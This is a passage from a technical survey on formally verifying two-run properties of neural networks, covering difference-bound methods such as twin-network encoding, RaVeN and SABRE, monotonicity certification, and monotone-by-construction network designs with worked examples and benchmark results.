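As described in the first section, the monotonicity generator wrongly lets features other than i differ between the two inputs. An easy fix is for the generator to take the n features of one input plus a second value for feature i, and use the same values of the other features in both runs. The box then has n + 1 dimensions instead of 2n.

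The construction also works for more than two runs. One example is a fairness condition requiring that changing a sensitive attribute never changes the label. The larger network contains one copy of N for each value of the attribute. Boetius and Leue consider this condition too simple for real use, because any network that never receives the attribute trivially satisfies it.

They report no experiments and leave testing to future work. They suggest αβ-CROWN as a promising verifier because it accepts networks with this kind of branching structure. With VNN-LIB 2.0, users don't have to merge the copies themselves.

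A complete verifier could in principle settle every such query about a ReLU network, but verifying two copies of the network squares the number of possible on/off patterns of the ReLUs. According to Boetius and Leue, the verifiers available in 2017 could not handle global robustness in practice.

### What approximate bounds lose on two copies

The small network from the first section shows why approximate bounds don't solve this problem. On the unit square, its score s₀ = h₁ + h₂ + 0.5 changes by at most 0.2 when each input changes by at most 0.1. Interval propagation bounds s₀ between 0.5 and 3.5 in each copy. These bounds allow the two scores to differ by as much as 3, 15 times the true limit.

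The triangle relaxation does better, giving a limit of 0.7, because a linear program can include the condition that the two inputs are close. The remaining error comes from the neuron h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), whose input ranges from −1 to 1. When x₁ = x₂, the triangle allows any value of h₂ from 0 to 0.5, and the two copies can take different values in that range. The relaxation therefore allows the scores to differ by 0.5 even when both runs receive the same input. The computed limit never falls below 0.5, however small ε is, although the true limit shrinks to zero as ε does.

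### The difference between two ReLU outputs

We can avoid this error by asking how much a ReLU can change the difference between two runs. Suppose its input is v in one run and v + Δv in the other, and let Δz be the difference between the outputs:

Δz = max(0, v + Δv) − max(0, v).

If Δv ≥ 0, then Δz ≥ 0, because a ReLU never reverses an order. Also, max(0, v) + Δv is at least 0 and at least v + Δv, so it is at least max(0, v + Δv). This means that Δz ≤ Δv. If Δv is negative, we can swap the two runs and apply the same argument. So Δz always lies between 0 and Δv, whatever v is. (LipSDP relies on the same fact.)

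Weighted sums are even simpler, because the weight matrix maps the differences before the layer exactly to the differences after it.

If we know the sign of Δv, the condition "Δz lies between 0 and Δv" consists of two linear inequalities. If Δv can have either sign, the allowed pairs (Δv, Δz) form two triangles that touch at the origin, like a bow tie. This shape isn't convex, so a linear program has to use a larger region. For Δv between l < 0 and u > 0, the smallest convex region has these bounds:

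l(u − Δv)/(u − l) ≤ Δz ≤ u(Δv − l)/(u − l).

The upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower one from (l, l) to (u, 0). For example, if Δv lies between −0.2 and 0.2, these bounds allow Δz to be as large as 0.1 when Δv = 0, although the true value is 0. But this error is proportional to the range of the difference, so it approaches 0 as ε does.

In the small network, the inputs of both hidden neurons change by at most 0.2, which on its own only limits the change in s₀ to 0.4. A linear program does better because it also contains the relation between the two neurons. If the inputs change by a and b, the upper bounds give

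Δh₁ + Δh₂ ≤ (a + b + 0.2)/2 + (a − b + 0.2)/2 = a + 0.2 ≤ 0.3.

This is still above the true limit of 0.2, but less than half the 0.7 from the two separately relaxed copies.

### The twin-network encoding

*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) uses these bounds to certify global robustness over a network's whole input domain. Its encoding still contains two copies of the network, but it adds variables for the difference between the copies at every hidden neuron, before and after the ReLU. It relaxes the ReLU in one copy with the usual triangle and applies the two linear bounds to the difference, instead of relaxing the other copy separately.

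The algorithm works through the network from input to output. For each neuron, it considers only the last W layers up to that neuron and computes one range for the neuron's value in a single run and another for the difference between runs. Later steps use these ranges as assumptions. The ranges therefore form a relational contract, with the intermediate relation "each value lies in this interval, and each difference lies in that one". For the small network, the proof gives 0.4 with W = 1, where it goes layer by layer, and 0.3 with W = 2, where the program covers both layers at once.

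Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs between −1 and 1:

p = max(0, a + 0.5b),  q = max(0, b − 0.5a),  z = max(0, p − q)

When each input changes by at most 0.1, the output z changes by at most 0.2. If we pass only the values of each copy from the first layer to the second, the limit we can prove is 1.5. Passing the differences as well reduces it to 0.3. The linear program for the whole network gives a limit of 0.275.

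We can improve the last number by hand. The relaxation of the first layer already limits the change in p − q to 0.25, and the final ReLU can't increase a difference, so z also changes by at most 0.25. (The paper's result for relaxing two copies without tracking differences appears to be wrong. It gives a range from −2.85 to 1.5 for the change in z. But the same relaxation keeps z between 0 and 1.44 in each copy, so z can't change by more than 1.44.)

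Wang and colleagues report that their method can certify networks with more than 5,000 neurons within five hours. Exact methods couldn't certify networks with more than 64 neurons within a day. The certified limits are upper bounds, so they may be larger than the true limits.

### RaVeN and its DiffPoly bounds

Wang and colleagues' bounds on a difference don't depend on whether the neuron is on or off in each run, but knowing this can help. If the neuron is on in both runs, Δz equals Δv, and if it is off in both, Δz is zero. Banerjee, Xu and Singh's verifier RaVeN (*Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, 2024) uses this information along with bounds on differences, which it computes with a method called DiffPoly.

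For each neuron, DiffPoly stores lower and upper bounds on its value in each run and on the difference between runs. Each bound is stored as both a number and a formula, which is a weighted sum of values and differences from earlier neurons. To bound a difference in a late layer, DiffPoly replaces each term in its formula with that term's own formula, and continues back towards the input. This process, called back-substitution, allows terms to cancel, whereas separate numerical ranges would treat them as independent.

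For example, the earlier proof that s₁ is monotone in x₁ on the unit square needed the relation Δh₂ ≤ Δh₁. Separate numerical ranges for the two differences lose this relation, but DiffPoly's formulas keep it because they express both differences in terms of the change in x₁.

DiffPoly also works for smooth activations such as the sigmoid, using their smallest and largest slopes over the input range. If a sigmoid's input lies between −2 and 2 in both runs, its slope is between about 0.105 and 0.25, so the output difference is between about 0.105 and 0.25 times the input difference.

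These formulas make the bounds tighter but less modular. They refer to earlier neurons, so they can be interpreted only together with the layers that contain those neurons, whereas a pair of numerical ranges at a layer boundary can serve as a contract without access to the earlier layers. RaVeN's final step is also a single optimisation problem that covers all layers and all runs.

#### One perturbation for several images

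Banerjee and colleagues tested RaVeN mainly on universal adversarial perturbations, where the attacker must add the same perturbation to several images. The goal is to determine how many of those images the network will still classify correctly in the worst case. Such an attacker is easier to defend against than one who can choose a separate perturbation for each image, and they consider it more realistic.

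Their worked example has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two scores:

p = max(0, a − b),  q = max(0, b − 2a),  scores p − q and q − p

The two "images" are (14, 11), for which the first score should be at least as large as the second, and (11, 14), for which the reverse should hold. The attacker can change each coordinate by up to 6. This is enough to make the network misclassify either image on its own, but no single perturbation makes it misclassify both.

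The proof needs only the order between the two runs. For any shared perturbation, the input of the first ReLU is 6 larger for the first image than for the second, and the input of the second ReLU is 9 smaller. Since ReLUs preserve order, p − q is at least as large for the first image as for the second. If the attack makes the network misclassify the first image, p − q is negative for that image. It is then negative for the second image too, so the network classifies the second image correctly.

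Banerjee and colleagues compare several automatic methods on this example. Bounding each run separately fails, since p − q and q − p can each be negative. The other methods compute a number that has to be at least 0 for the proof to succeed:

| What the method relates between the two runs | Result |
|---|---|
| Inputs only | −5.306 |
| Inputs, with constraints for every layer | −1.564 |
| Inputs, every layer, and the differences at each neuron | 0 (proved) |

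RaVeN extends difference tracking to k images by applying DiffPoly to every pair of runs. It then combines all the constraints in one optimization problem and uses integer variables only to count misclassified images. With five images and ten classes, that takes 55 integer variables, regardless of the network's size.

On one CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation of at most 8/255 per pixel value, RaVeN guaranteed an average accuracy of 37% on sets of five images. Without the difference constraints, the guarantee fell to 15%. The branch-and-bound verifiers MN-BaB and αβ-CROWN, with up to two minutes for each image, took longer than RaVeN but guaranteed only 25% and 16%. They analysed each image separately, so their guarantees had to hold even against an attacker who can choose a new perturbation for each one.

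The gap was larger for strings of 20 handwritten zeros and ones. With a shared perturbation of 0.25, RaVeN proved that a ReLU network would misread at most 10 digits on average. The bounds from MN-BaB and αβ-CROWN were 18 and 18.5. RaVeN took about 5 seconds per string, and the other two took over three minutes. On a sigmoid network with small perturbations, however, αβ-CROWN gave better bounds than RaVeN.

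#### Monotonicity

The monotonicity experiments used much smaller networks and only checked ranges around individual data points. One network, trained on census data, had two hidden layers of ten tanh neurons, and its output should be monotone in five of the features. Compared with an earlier verifier called Pasado, RaVeN proved slightly fewer claims for narrow ranges (92% against 94%) but far more for the widest range (66% against 2%). Before each proof, RaVeN split the range of the changing feature into smaller parts, which takes little computation because only one feature differs between the runs.

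The other network estimated house prices and had a single hidden layer of 12 ReLUs. An earlier method by Liu and colleagues proved monotonicity in one feature for all 98 test inputs. DiffPoly proved it for 95 or 96 of them, depending on the range, but took 0.02 seconds instead of 0.25. On a network this small, DiffPoly saves little time and fails to prove two or three cases that the earlier method proves.

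### Splitting on the sign of a difference

Most of the remaining error in the difference bounds comes from neurons where the sign of Δv is unknown. The tool SABRE, by Fukuda and colleagues, removes this error by branch and bound. It starts with RaVeN's bounds and, if they don't prove the claim, picks a neuron and splits the problem into the cases Δv ≥ 0 and Δv ≤ 0. Each case contains one half of the bow tie, which is a triangle and so needs no further relaxation.

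In the small network, one such split is enough to reach the true limit for s₀. The neuron h₁ is always on, so Δh₁ = a + b. For h₂ there are two cases:

- If a ≥ b, then Δh₂ ≤ a − b, so s₀ rises by at most 2a ≤ 0.2.
- If a ≤ b, then Δh₂ ≤ 0, so s₀ rises by at most a + b ≤ 0.2.

By symmetry, s₀ can't fall by more than 0.2 either. An ordinary verifier would have to split on whether h₂ is on or off in each of the two runs, which gives up to four cases instead of two.

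SABRE's choice of which neuron to split matters a great deal. The dual objective of the linear program bounds the output difference by a sum of terms for individual neurons. SABRE uses these terms to estimate how much each possible split would tighten the final bound, without solving a new linear program for each one.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 global robustness problems. ACAS Xu is a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, and GTSRB consists of images of German traffic signs. The MNIST problems use one fully connected and one convolutional network. The table shows how many problems RaVeN solved, and how many more each splitting method solved after RaVeN had failed. The last column refers to a method that splits on whether a neuron is on or off in one run:

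| Data set | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by on/off splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |
| Total | | 817 | 115 | 204 | 93 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 problems, or 39%. When Fukuda and colleagues replaced SABRE's selection rule with random choices, added solutions fell from 204 to 116. Another version of on/off splitting, which used the difference bounds to choose neurons, added 98 solutions.

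The comparison does not include RABBit, a 2024 tool and the only earlier one to use branch and bound for relational claims. RABBit was designed for universal perturbations, and it splits on individual runs. Fukuda and colleagues couldn't apply it directly to global robustness, so they wrote the on/off method in the table to imitate its strategy. The results therefore don't show how well a version of RABBit tuned for global robustness would do.

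#### Why CIFAR-10 is different

On CIFAR-10, on/off splits solved more problems than SABRE, but only when the two inputs had to be very close. The table shows the number of added solutions for each maximum distance between the inputs:

| Distance | SABRE | On/off splits |
|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 5 | 16 |
| 2/256 | 10 | 8 |
| 3/256 | 8 | 4 |

Fukuda and colleagues suggest that splitting on the sign of a difference helps less when the differences are small. They also found that the CIFAR-10 network has many more unstable neurons than the other convolutional networks, so each split on a difference makes only a small local improvement.

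This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the problems with larger distances also covered larger regions of inputs and had longer time limits, up to two hours instead of 30 minutes. In a small region, fewer neurons can switch between on and off, which might by itself favour on/off splits.

#### More changing inputs

In another test, Fukuda and colleagues let only some of the input dimensions differ between the runs. They used 45 problems for each setting:

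| Share of inputs that can change | SABRE | On/off splits | Unstable ReLUs (of 2,068) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 41 | 39 | 17 |
| 25% | 40 | 28 | 36 |
| 50% | 35 | 20 | 83 |
| 100% | 24 | 15 | 406 |

SABRE scaled better than on/off splits with the number of changing inputs, but its count still fell from 41 to 24 as the number of unstable ReLUs rose more than twentyfold.

#### How global the image problems are

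Although these are formally global robustness problems, the image problems cover only small regions. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, each pixel value in both inputs had to lie within 2 to 12 steps of its value in one seed image, on a 256-step scale. The two inputs also had to lie within 1 to 3 steps of each other. A proof for one seed image therefore doesn't apply to most other images. Only the ACAS Xu problems used regions based on the system's operating conditions.

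These choices reflect the available benchmarks. The data sets are standard in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, but the original benchmarks typically concern local robustness, so Fukuda and colleagues had to formulate the two-run claims themselves.

A one-run proof over the same region is enough to show that the label doesn't change near the seed image. A two-run proof also limits how much the scores can change between any two nearby inputs in that region.

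### What the sign of a difference can't show

Some true claims remain out of reach even after SABRE has split on every difference. The block x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) from the previous section, where k copies in a row gave a bound of 2ᵏ, is a simple example. Let u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, −x), and suppose that x rises by d > 0. The difference bounds give

0 ≤ Δu ≤ d and −d ≤ Δv ≤ 0.

We can therefore bound the rise in the output u − v only by 2d, although it is always exactly d. Splitting on the sign of a difference doesn't help, because we already know that the input of the first ReLU rises and that of the second falls.

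Adding the usual triangles for each run doesn't help either. Suppose x ranges from −2 to 2, and consider the inputs −0.5 and 0.5, which differ by 1. For −0.5, the triangles allow u = 0 and v = 1, and for 0.5 they allow u = 1 and v = 0. These values also satisfy the difference bounds. The output then rises from −1 to 1, a change of 2. So even with unlimited time, SABRE can't prove the true claim that the output changes by at most 1.5 when the input changes by at most 1.

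Splitting on the sign of x in each run solves the problem:

- If x is positive or zero in both runs, u rises by d and v stays at zero.
- If x is negative or zero in both runs, u stays at zero and v falls by d.
- If x rises from a negative value −r to a positive value s, u rises by s and v falls by r, and r + s = d.

The output rises by exactly d in every case, so the bound is 1 times the input change, as it should be.

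This is why SABRE is incomplete, as Fukuda and colleagues acknowledge. The output depends on whether a neuron is on, off or switching, which can't be determined just from knowing that the neuron's input rises. A search over every neuron's on/off state in both runs would be complete, but it can need up to four cases per neuron. Fukuda and colleagues propose combining both kinds of split in future work, but say it isn't obvious when a verifier should switch between them.

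## Can monotonicity be proved one layer at a time?

A monotonicity contract can be simpler than a limit on change because it only has to state the direction in which each neuron's value changes, not how far. For some networks, checking the signs of the weights is enough to prove monotonicity. Most trained networks don't have the signs this proof needs, so proving them monotone takes relations between different neurons or a computationally heavy search. One can also design a network so that its weights always have the right signs, but this restricts the functions it can compute or makes it larger.

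### Reading the signs of the weights

For two vectors, z ≤ z′ means that each coordinate of z is at most the corresponding coordinate of z′. A layer that computes σ(Wz + b) preserves this order if W has no negative weights and the activation σ never decreases. When z ≤ z′, every coordinate of W(z′ − z) is a sum of nonnegative numbers, so Wz + b ≤ Wz′ + b, and applying σ keeps the order. By the chaining rule, any number of such layers in sequence also preserves it. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) uses this argument to prove that its networks are monotone.

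The same idea works with some negative weights if we mark each neuron as rising or falling in the chosen feature. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) state in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that composing two rising functions or two falling functions gives a rising function, while composing one of each gives a falling function. A neuron is therefore rising if it puts positive weights only on rising neurons and negative weights only on falling ones. It can put any weight on neurons that don't depend on the feature.

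In the small network from the first section, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) rises with x₂ and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) falls. In the score s₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ − 1, the rising neuron has a positive weight and the falling neuron has a negative one, so s₁ is monotone in x₂ on the whole plane.

The marks prove monotonicity exactly when no path from the feature to the output has a negative product of weights. Liu, Han and colleagues call this check sign verification in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020). They write that a network with two weight matrices is monotonic if the matrix product W₂W₁ has no negative entries. This is wrong, because each entry adds up the weight products of several paths, and a positive product can outweigh a negative one. For the network 2max(0, x) − max(0, x + 1), W₂W₁ is 2 − 1 = 1, but the output falls from 0 to −1 as x rises from −1 to 0.

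### A monotone network with the wrong signs

The signs can also fail to prove a true claim. Let u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, x − 1), and consider

f(x) = 2u − v.

The slope of f is 0 when x is negative, 2 between 0 and 1, and 1 after that, so f is monotone. Both neurons rise with x, but v has a negative weight. The contract "u ≤ u′ and v ≤ v′" allows v to rise by 1 while u stays the same, which would lower f by 1.

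Bounding the two differences separately doesn't prove monotonicity. If x rises by d, each neuron rises by between 0 and d, so these bounds only show that f changes by between −d and 2d. Splitting on the sign of a difference can't improve this, because we already know both signs. Adding the triangle relaxation for each run isn't enough either. If x ranges from −1 to 3, the triangles and the difference bounds together still allow u to stay at 0.8 while v rises from 0.1 to 0.3 when x goes from 0.4 to 0.6.

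The missing fact is that v never rises by more than u does. To see this, note that u − v equals x clipped to the range from 0 to 1, which never falls when x rises. So 0 ≤ Δv ≤ Δu, and

Δf = 2Δu − Δv ≥ Δu ≥ 0.

This is still a layer-by-layer proof, because the first layer guarantees Δv ≤ Δu and the proof for the second layer uses nothing else about the first. We could also keep the simple order contract by applying it to u and u − v instead of u and v, since u and u − v both rise with x and f is their sum.

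The right combination of neurons can be hard to find. When two neurons have the same incoming weights and differ only in their biases, as here, the one with the lower bias never rises by more than the other. Trained neurons will rarely have such similar weights. A layer of 100 neurons has 9,900 ordered pairs to consider, and sometimes no pair is enough because it takes two neurons together to offset the effect of a third.

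### Checking the slope of a trained network

For a trained network, we can let a solver look for a negative slope instead of guessing relations. Liu and colleagues do this for networks with one hidden layer,

N(x) = Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

Let zᵢ be 1 if neuron i is on and 0 if it is off. The slope of N in feature k is Σ aᵢwᵢₖzᵢ, where wᵢₖ is the weight from feature k to neuron i. A mixed-integer linear program, which combines linear inequalities with variables that must be whole numbers, finds the smallest slope over a box of inputs. If the smallest slope is not negative, N is monotone in feature k over that box.

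In the example, the slope is 2z₁ − z₂. It is negative only if the first neuron is off and the second is on, which would require x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1. The solver can therefore rule out this case without being given the relation Δv ≤ Δu. However, the solver must require the zᵢ to be whole numbers. If they can take any value between 0 and 1, with x again between −1 and 3, the computed minimum slope is −0.5.

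The check can occasionally reject a monotone network. When a neuron's input is exactly zero, the constraints allow zᵢ to be either 0 or 1. For 2max(0, x) − max(0, x), which equals max(0, x), the solver can turn the first neuron off and the second on at x = 0 and report a slope of −1.

Checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete, so the search can take very long. Liu and colleagues needed less than 4 seconds for 100 hidden neurons on a computer with 48 cores, but they consider exact solutions impractical for around 1,000 neurons. For deeper networks, they therefore cut the network into blocks of two layers and check each block separately. The intermediate relation is again an order, in which half of the neurons at each cut may only rise and the other half have the same values in both runs because they have no connection to the monotone features. Blocks of one layer would be easier to check, but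 the check would only test the signs of the weights. The function f above passes as a two-layer block but fails if we cut it in the middle.

A network can be monotone even if its blocks are not. If the first block computes −x and the second reverses the sign again, the network returns x, but both blocks fail the check. Liu and colleagues avoid such cases by penalising negative slopes in every block at 1,024 random points per training step, and they increase the penalty tenfold whenever verification fails.

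In four networks they trained, between 28% and 43% of the paths from monotone features to the output had a negative product, so a sign check could not have proved these networks monotone. On COMPAS, a data set of criminal records used to predict whether someone will reoffend, their network was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 67.3% for a network with the same structure but only non-negative weights.

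*A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) follows a similar cycle. It trains an ordinary network, tries to certify it with the LipVor algorithm, and fine-tunes it with a penalty where it is not yet monotone.

### Bounding the slope without a search

For smooth activations such as tanh, which have no on/off states to enumerate, we can bound the slope by applying the chain rule to ranges. Each neuron's contract then gives a range for its value and a range for its slope with respect to the chosen feature. If the slope of the output is positive over the whole region, the network is monotone in that feature there.

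Using a separate slope range for each neuron has the same weakness as using separate difference bounds. In the example f, both neurons have slopes between 0 and 1, so the output's slope is bounded between −1 and 2.

Singh and colleagues compare three versions of the method on the census-income network that RaVeN's developers also used. The interval version stores only a range for each quantity. The zonotope version writes each quantity as a weighted sum of shared error terms, so it can represent some relations between neurons. The third, Pasado, also improves the handling of the chain rule, which multiplies the slope of an activation by the slope of its input. It bounds the product in one step instead of bounding each factor and then multiplying the bounds.

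The test varied five features together around each of 100 people in the data, which gave 500 slopes to bound. A radius of 0.4, for example, covered ages from 33 to 44 and working weeks from 35.5 to 45.4 hours. It also covered negative capital gains and losses, which are unrealistic inputs. A slope counted as verified if its range excluded zero, whether the slope was positive or negative.

The interval version proved far fewer claims once the radius reached 0.05. The zonotope version and Pasado did about equally well up to 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.6, the zonotope version's count fell almost to zero while Pasado's stayed high, and beyond 0.6 all three methods failed on most features. The average running times were 0.08 seconds for the interval version, 12 for the zonotope version and 39 for Pasado. RaVeN has since done better than Pasado for wide ranges.

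These checks came from programs written specifically for monotonicity or derivatives, but general verifiers are becoming a realistic alternative. In the 2026 verification competition, every benchmark in the main track was available in VNN-LIB 2.0, a format that supports queries about two runs of a network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the tools could handle most of the benchmarks in the new format.

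### Correcting the output instead of proving a claim

When a network is not monotone, we can also correct its predictions. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues, 2020) replaces the network N with its upper envelope. At an input x, the envelope is the largest value of N(x′) over all x′ whose monotone features are no larger than those of x and whose other features are the same. Raising a monotone feature of x only adds candidates for x′, so the maximum can't fall, and the envelope is monotone whatever N computes. A lower envelope works the same way, with the smallest value over all x′ whose monotone features are at least as large.

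The two envelopes can be very different, as they are for the score s₀ = h₁ + h₂ + 0.5. At x₁ = 0, this score equals |x₂| + 0.5, which is not monotone in x₂. If x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, the upper envelope is 1.5 everywhere, while the lower envelope is 0.5 for negative x₂ and equals s₀ for positive x₂. Sivaraman and colleagues use whichever envelope fits the training data better.

The tool, called COMET, computes the envelope separately at each new input x. A solver searches for the x′ that gives the largest value, which is a one-run problem because x is fixed. On a data set about the fuel consumption of cars, this search added a few seconds per prediction, while finding the worst pair of inputs in the whole domain took 48 minutes for a single feature.

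Sivaraman and colleagues tested COMET on four data sets, about cars, house prices, heart disease and incomes. After ordinary training, the solver found monotonicity violations for up to half of the examples in the car data and up to 98% in one of the other data sets. The envelopes hardly affected accuracy, which stayed at 85% for heart disease and 84% for incomes. For cars, the mean squared error changed from 9.33 to between 9.19 and 9.63, depending on the features.

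However, the solver has to run for every prediction, and its running time grows with the size of the network. Since 2020, researchers have found network designs that are monotone from the start and predict at least as well, so there is less reason to use the solver.

### Networks that are monotone by construction

We can guarantee monotonicity by allowing only non-negative weights, but with ReLUs this rules out many monotone functions. A ReLU is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases, and adding or composing such functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function. The function f = 2u − v is not convex, because its slope drops from 2 to 1, so no ReLU network of any size can compute it with only non-negative weights.

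Such a network can't even approximate f closely. A convex function is never larger at 1 than the average of its values at 0 and 2. For f, the value at 1 is 2 and the average is 1.5, so any convex function differs from f by at least 0.25 at one of the three points. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) gives the example of √x between 0 and 1, where the error is at least 1/8.

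Other activations don't have this limit. Mikulincer and Reichman study the threshold activation, which outputs 1 if its input is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. They prove that four layers with non-negative weights can approximate every continuous monotone function on a box, however many inputs there are. An earlier construction needed one more layer than the number of inputs.

Two layers are not enough. Suppose a network should output 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 1 at (1, 1). Some neurons must switch on between (0, 0) and (1, 1). For each of them, doubling the larger of its two weights gives at least the sum of both, so the neuron is also on at (2, 0) or at (0, 2). The outputs at those two points therefore add up to at least 1, and they can't both be 0. (Mikulincer and Reichman leave out the point (0, 0), but the example fails without it. Their definition allows the output to have a bias,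 and a network that counts how many coordinates are at least 1 and subtracts 1 fits the other three points.)

Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers are also enough with ReLUs, if every second layer uses the mirrored activation −max(0, −z), which equals min(0, z). The ReLU is flat on the left and the mirrored version is flat on the right, so combining them gives functions that are flat at both ends. For example, 1 + min(0, u − 1) is x clipped to the range from 0 to 1. This gives

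f(x) = u + 1 + min(0, u − 1),

which has only non-negative weights. The function that failed the sign check as 2u − v passes it in this form.

Mirroring an activation has the same effect as reversing the signs of the weights before and after it. So a four-layer network with ordinary ReLUs and only non-positive weights can also approximate every monotone function, although one with only non-negative weights can't.

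In practice, Sartor and colleagues let each weight choose the version it needs. Their layer splits the weight matrix into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻ and computes

W⁺σ(z) + W⁻σ(−z) + b.

The first term rises with z because both of its factors preserve order, and the second rises because both of its factors reverse order. The layer is therefore monotone for all weights, so training can adjust them freely.

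The table shows their results next to those of two older approaches. Blog Feedback concerns the number of comments on blog posts, and lower values are better there and for cars:

| Approach | COMPAS, accuracy | Blog Feedback, error | Loan defaults, accuracy | Cars, squared error | Heart disease, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train and certify (2020) | 68.8% | 0.159 | 65.2% | – | – |
| Non-negative weights with sigmoids | 69.3% | 0.154 | 65.2% | 10.31 | 89% |
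| Layer with W⁺ and W⁻ | 69.5% | 0.149 | 65.4% | 7.34 | 94% |

Liu and colleagues reported in 2020 that certified networks did better than networks with non-negative weights, but that advantage disappears here. With sigmoids, which are not convex, networks with non-negative weights do at least as well as certified ones on all three data sets where both have results. On these small tabular data sets, there is little reason to train an unconstrained network and certify it afterwards.

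*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) presents another monotone design. It adapts a type of network that learns a separate curve for each connection, which lets a user inspect how each input contributes. The adapted network is monotone for all parameter values.

### The cost in size

Networks that can approximate every monotone function may need to be impractically large to do so. The general construction by Mikulincer and Reichman uses about (d + 2)(L√d/ε)ᵈ neurons for d inputs, where L is the function's Lipschitz constant and ε is the allowed error. This number grows exponentially with d, but it is only an upper bound on the size needed.

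They also prove that threshold networks with non-negative weights sometimes need exponentially many neurons. An ordinary threshold network can approximate a certain monotone function of d inputs, whose output changes at a moderate rate, to any fixed accuracy with a number of neurons polynomial in d. If the weights must be non-negative, staying within ½ of the function takes at least e^(d^α) neurons, for some fixed α > 0. The proof builds on a classic result that some monotone functions require exponentially larger logic circuits if negation is not allowed.

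So negative weights can be useful even when the function never decreases. A small network can compute intermediate values that move in the wrong direction and cancel them later. Such a network fails the sign contract, and a replacement that satisfies it may have to be exponentially larger. The theorem concerns a specially built function and threshold activations, so it doesn't show that networks predicting house prices or credit risk have this problem, and the benchmark results above suggest that they don't.

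### From order to robustness

Monotonicity on its own doesn't make a network robust. The function f(x) = 1000x is monotone, but it turns an input change of 0.01 into an output change of 10. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) reports that imposing monotonicity on selected parts of a language model makes it more robust, but this observation doesn't guarantee robustness.

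Monotonicity does make a network's output easy to bound. On a box of inputs, a monotone function has its smallest value at the corner where every input is smallest and its largest value at the opposite corner. Running the network at these two corners is therefore enough to find the exact range of the output, in any number of dimensions.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use this for systems that change over time, such as traffic networks, where more cars now never mean fewer cars later. If raising the state can't turn an unsafe state into a safe one, they can prove safety by checking the corners of finitely many boxes. The largest example had 13,659 state variables. Their method assumes the system is monotone without checking.

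Most classifiers are not monotone, and pixels have no natural direction. But Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification without Set Propagation*, extend the idea to other functions by building a network as a difference N = P − Q, where P and Q are monotone networks. On a box with lowest corner a and highest corner b,

P(a) − Q(b) ≤ N(x) ≤ P(b) − Q(a).

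This form is hardly restrictive. If a function never falls faster than K per unit of any input, adding K times the sum of the inputs makes it monotone, and subtracting the same term restores the original function.

How tight the bounds are depends on the choice of P and Q, however. Fingerhut and colleagues illustrate this with 1 − |x − 1|, which lies between 0 and 1 for x between 0 and 2. With P = x and Q = 2max(0, x − 1), the bounds are −2 and 2. With P = min(x, 1) and Q = max(0, x − 1), they are −1 and 1.

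No other choice can give a narrower range in this example. The function first rises by 1 and then falls by 1. P must rise by at least 1 to produce the rise, and Q must rise by at least 1 to produce the fall, so the two bounds are at least 2 apart. In general, the distance between the bounds is at least the total of the rises and falls along any path on which no input decreases. The bounds can be exact only if the function doesn't turn back within the box.

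Fingerhut and colleagues therefore train the network to keep the bounds close together, by adding the distance between them to the training objective as a penalty. On a simple function of one variable, this reduced the width of the bounds from 1.82 to 1.02 times the sampled range of outputs, without lowering accuracy. A penalty that was too strong reduced accuracy, because it flattened the network's function.

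The next table compares several ways to bound the same networks with eight layers, in a separate test. CROWN and α-CROWN are the relaxation methods on which αβ-CROWN builds:

| Method | Width of the bounds, relative to the sampled range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two corners | 1.05 | 0.21 ms |
| Interval propagation | 1.05 | 2.35 ms |
| CROWN | 1.26 | 53.8 ms |
| α-CROWN | 1.002 | 4,330 ms |

Interval propagation gives the same bounds as evaluating P and Q at the two corners. When no weight is negative, the lower end of each interval depends only on other lower ends, and likewise for upper ends, so both ends are values that P or Q actually computes. Box contracts, which lost so much precision in earlier sections, therefore lose none inside either subnetwork. All of the error comes from the final subtraction, where the bound combines the values of P and Q at opposite corners.

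The experiments cover small regression problems and models of physical systems, not image classifiers. The method also gave loose bounds on shallow networks. With two layers, they were 5.9 times as wide as the sampled range, compared with 1.08 times for zonotopes. Each pair of corners covers only one box, so a global robustness proof would need bounds for all the small boxes in the domain.

### Enforcing a relation with a simpler model

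*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) enforces two-run properties on networks of any design. It adds two simple models to a complex network h. For each input x, these models compute a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit r(x) for every value that h passes to the output layer. If h produces a value outside these limits, the network clips it to the nearer limit.

The clipping guarantees a contract at the last cut, whatever h computes. The clipped output lies between l(x) and r(x), or equals l(x) if the limits cross. A verifier can therefore ignore h and search for two inputs, and a point within each input's limits, that together violate the property. During training, the method adds a penalty for each violation it finds. Afterwards, it adjusts the simple models and the output layer until a complete search finds no violations.

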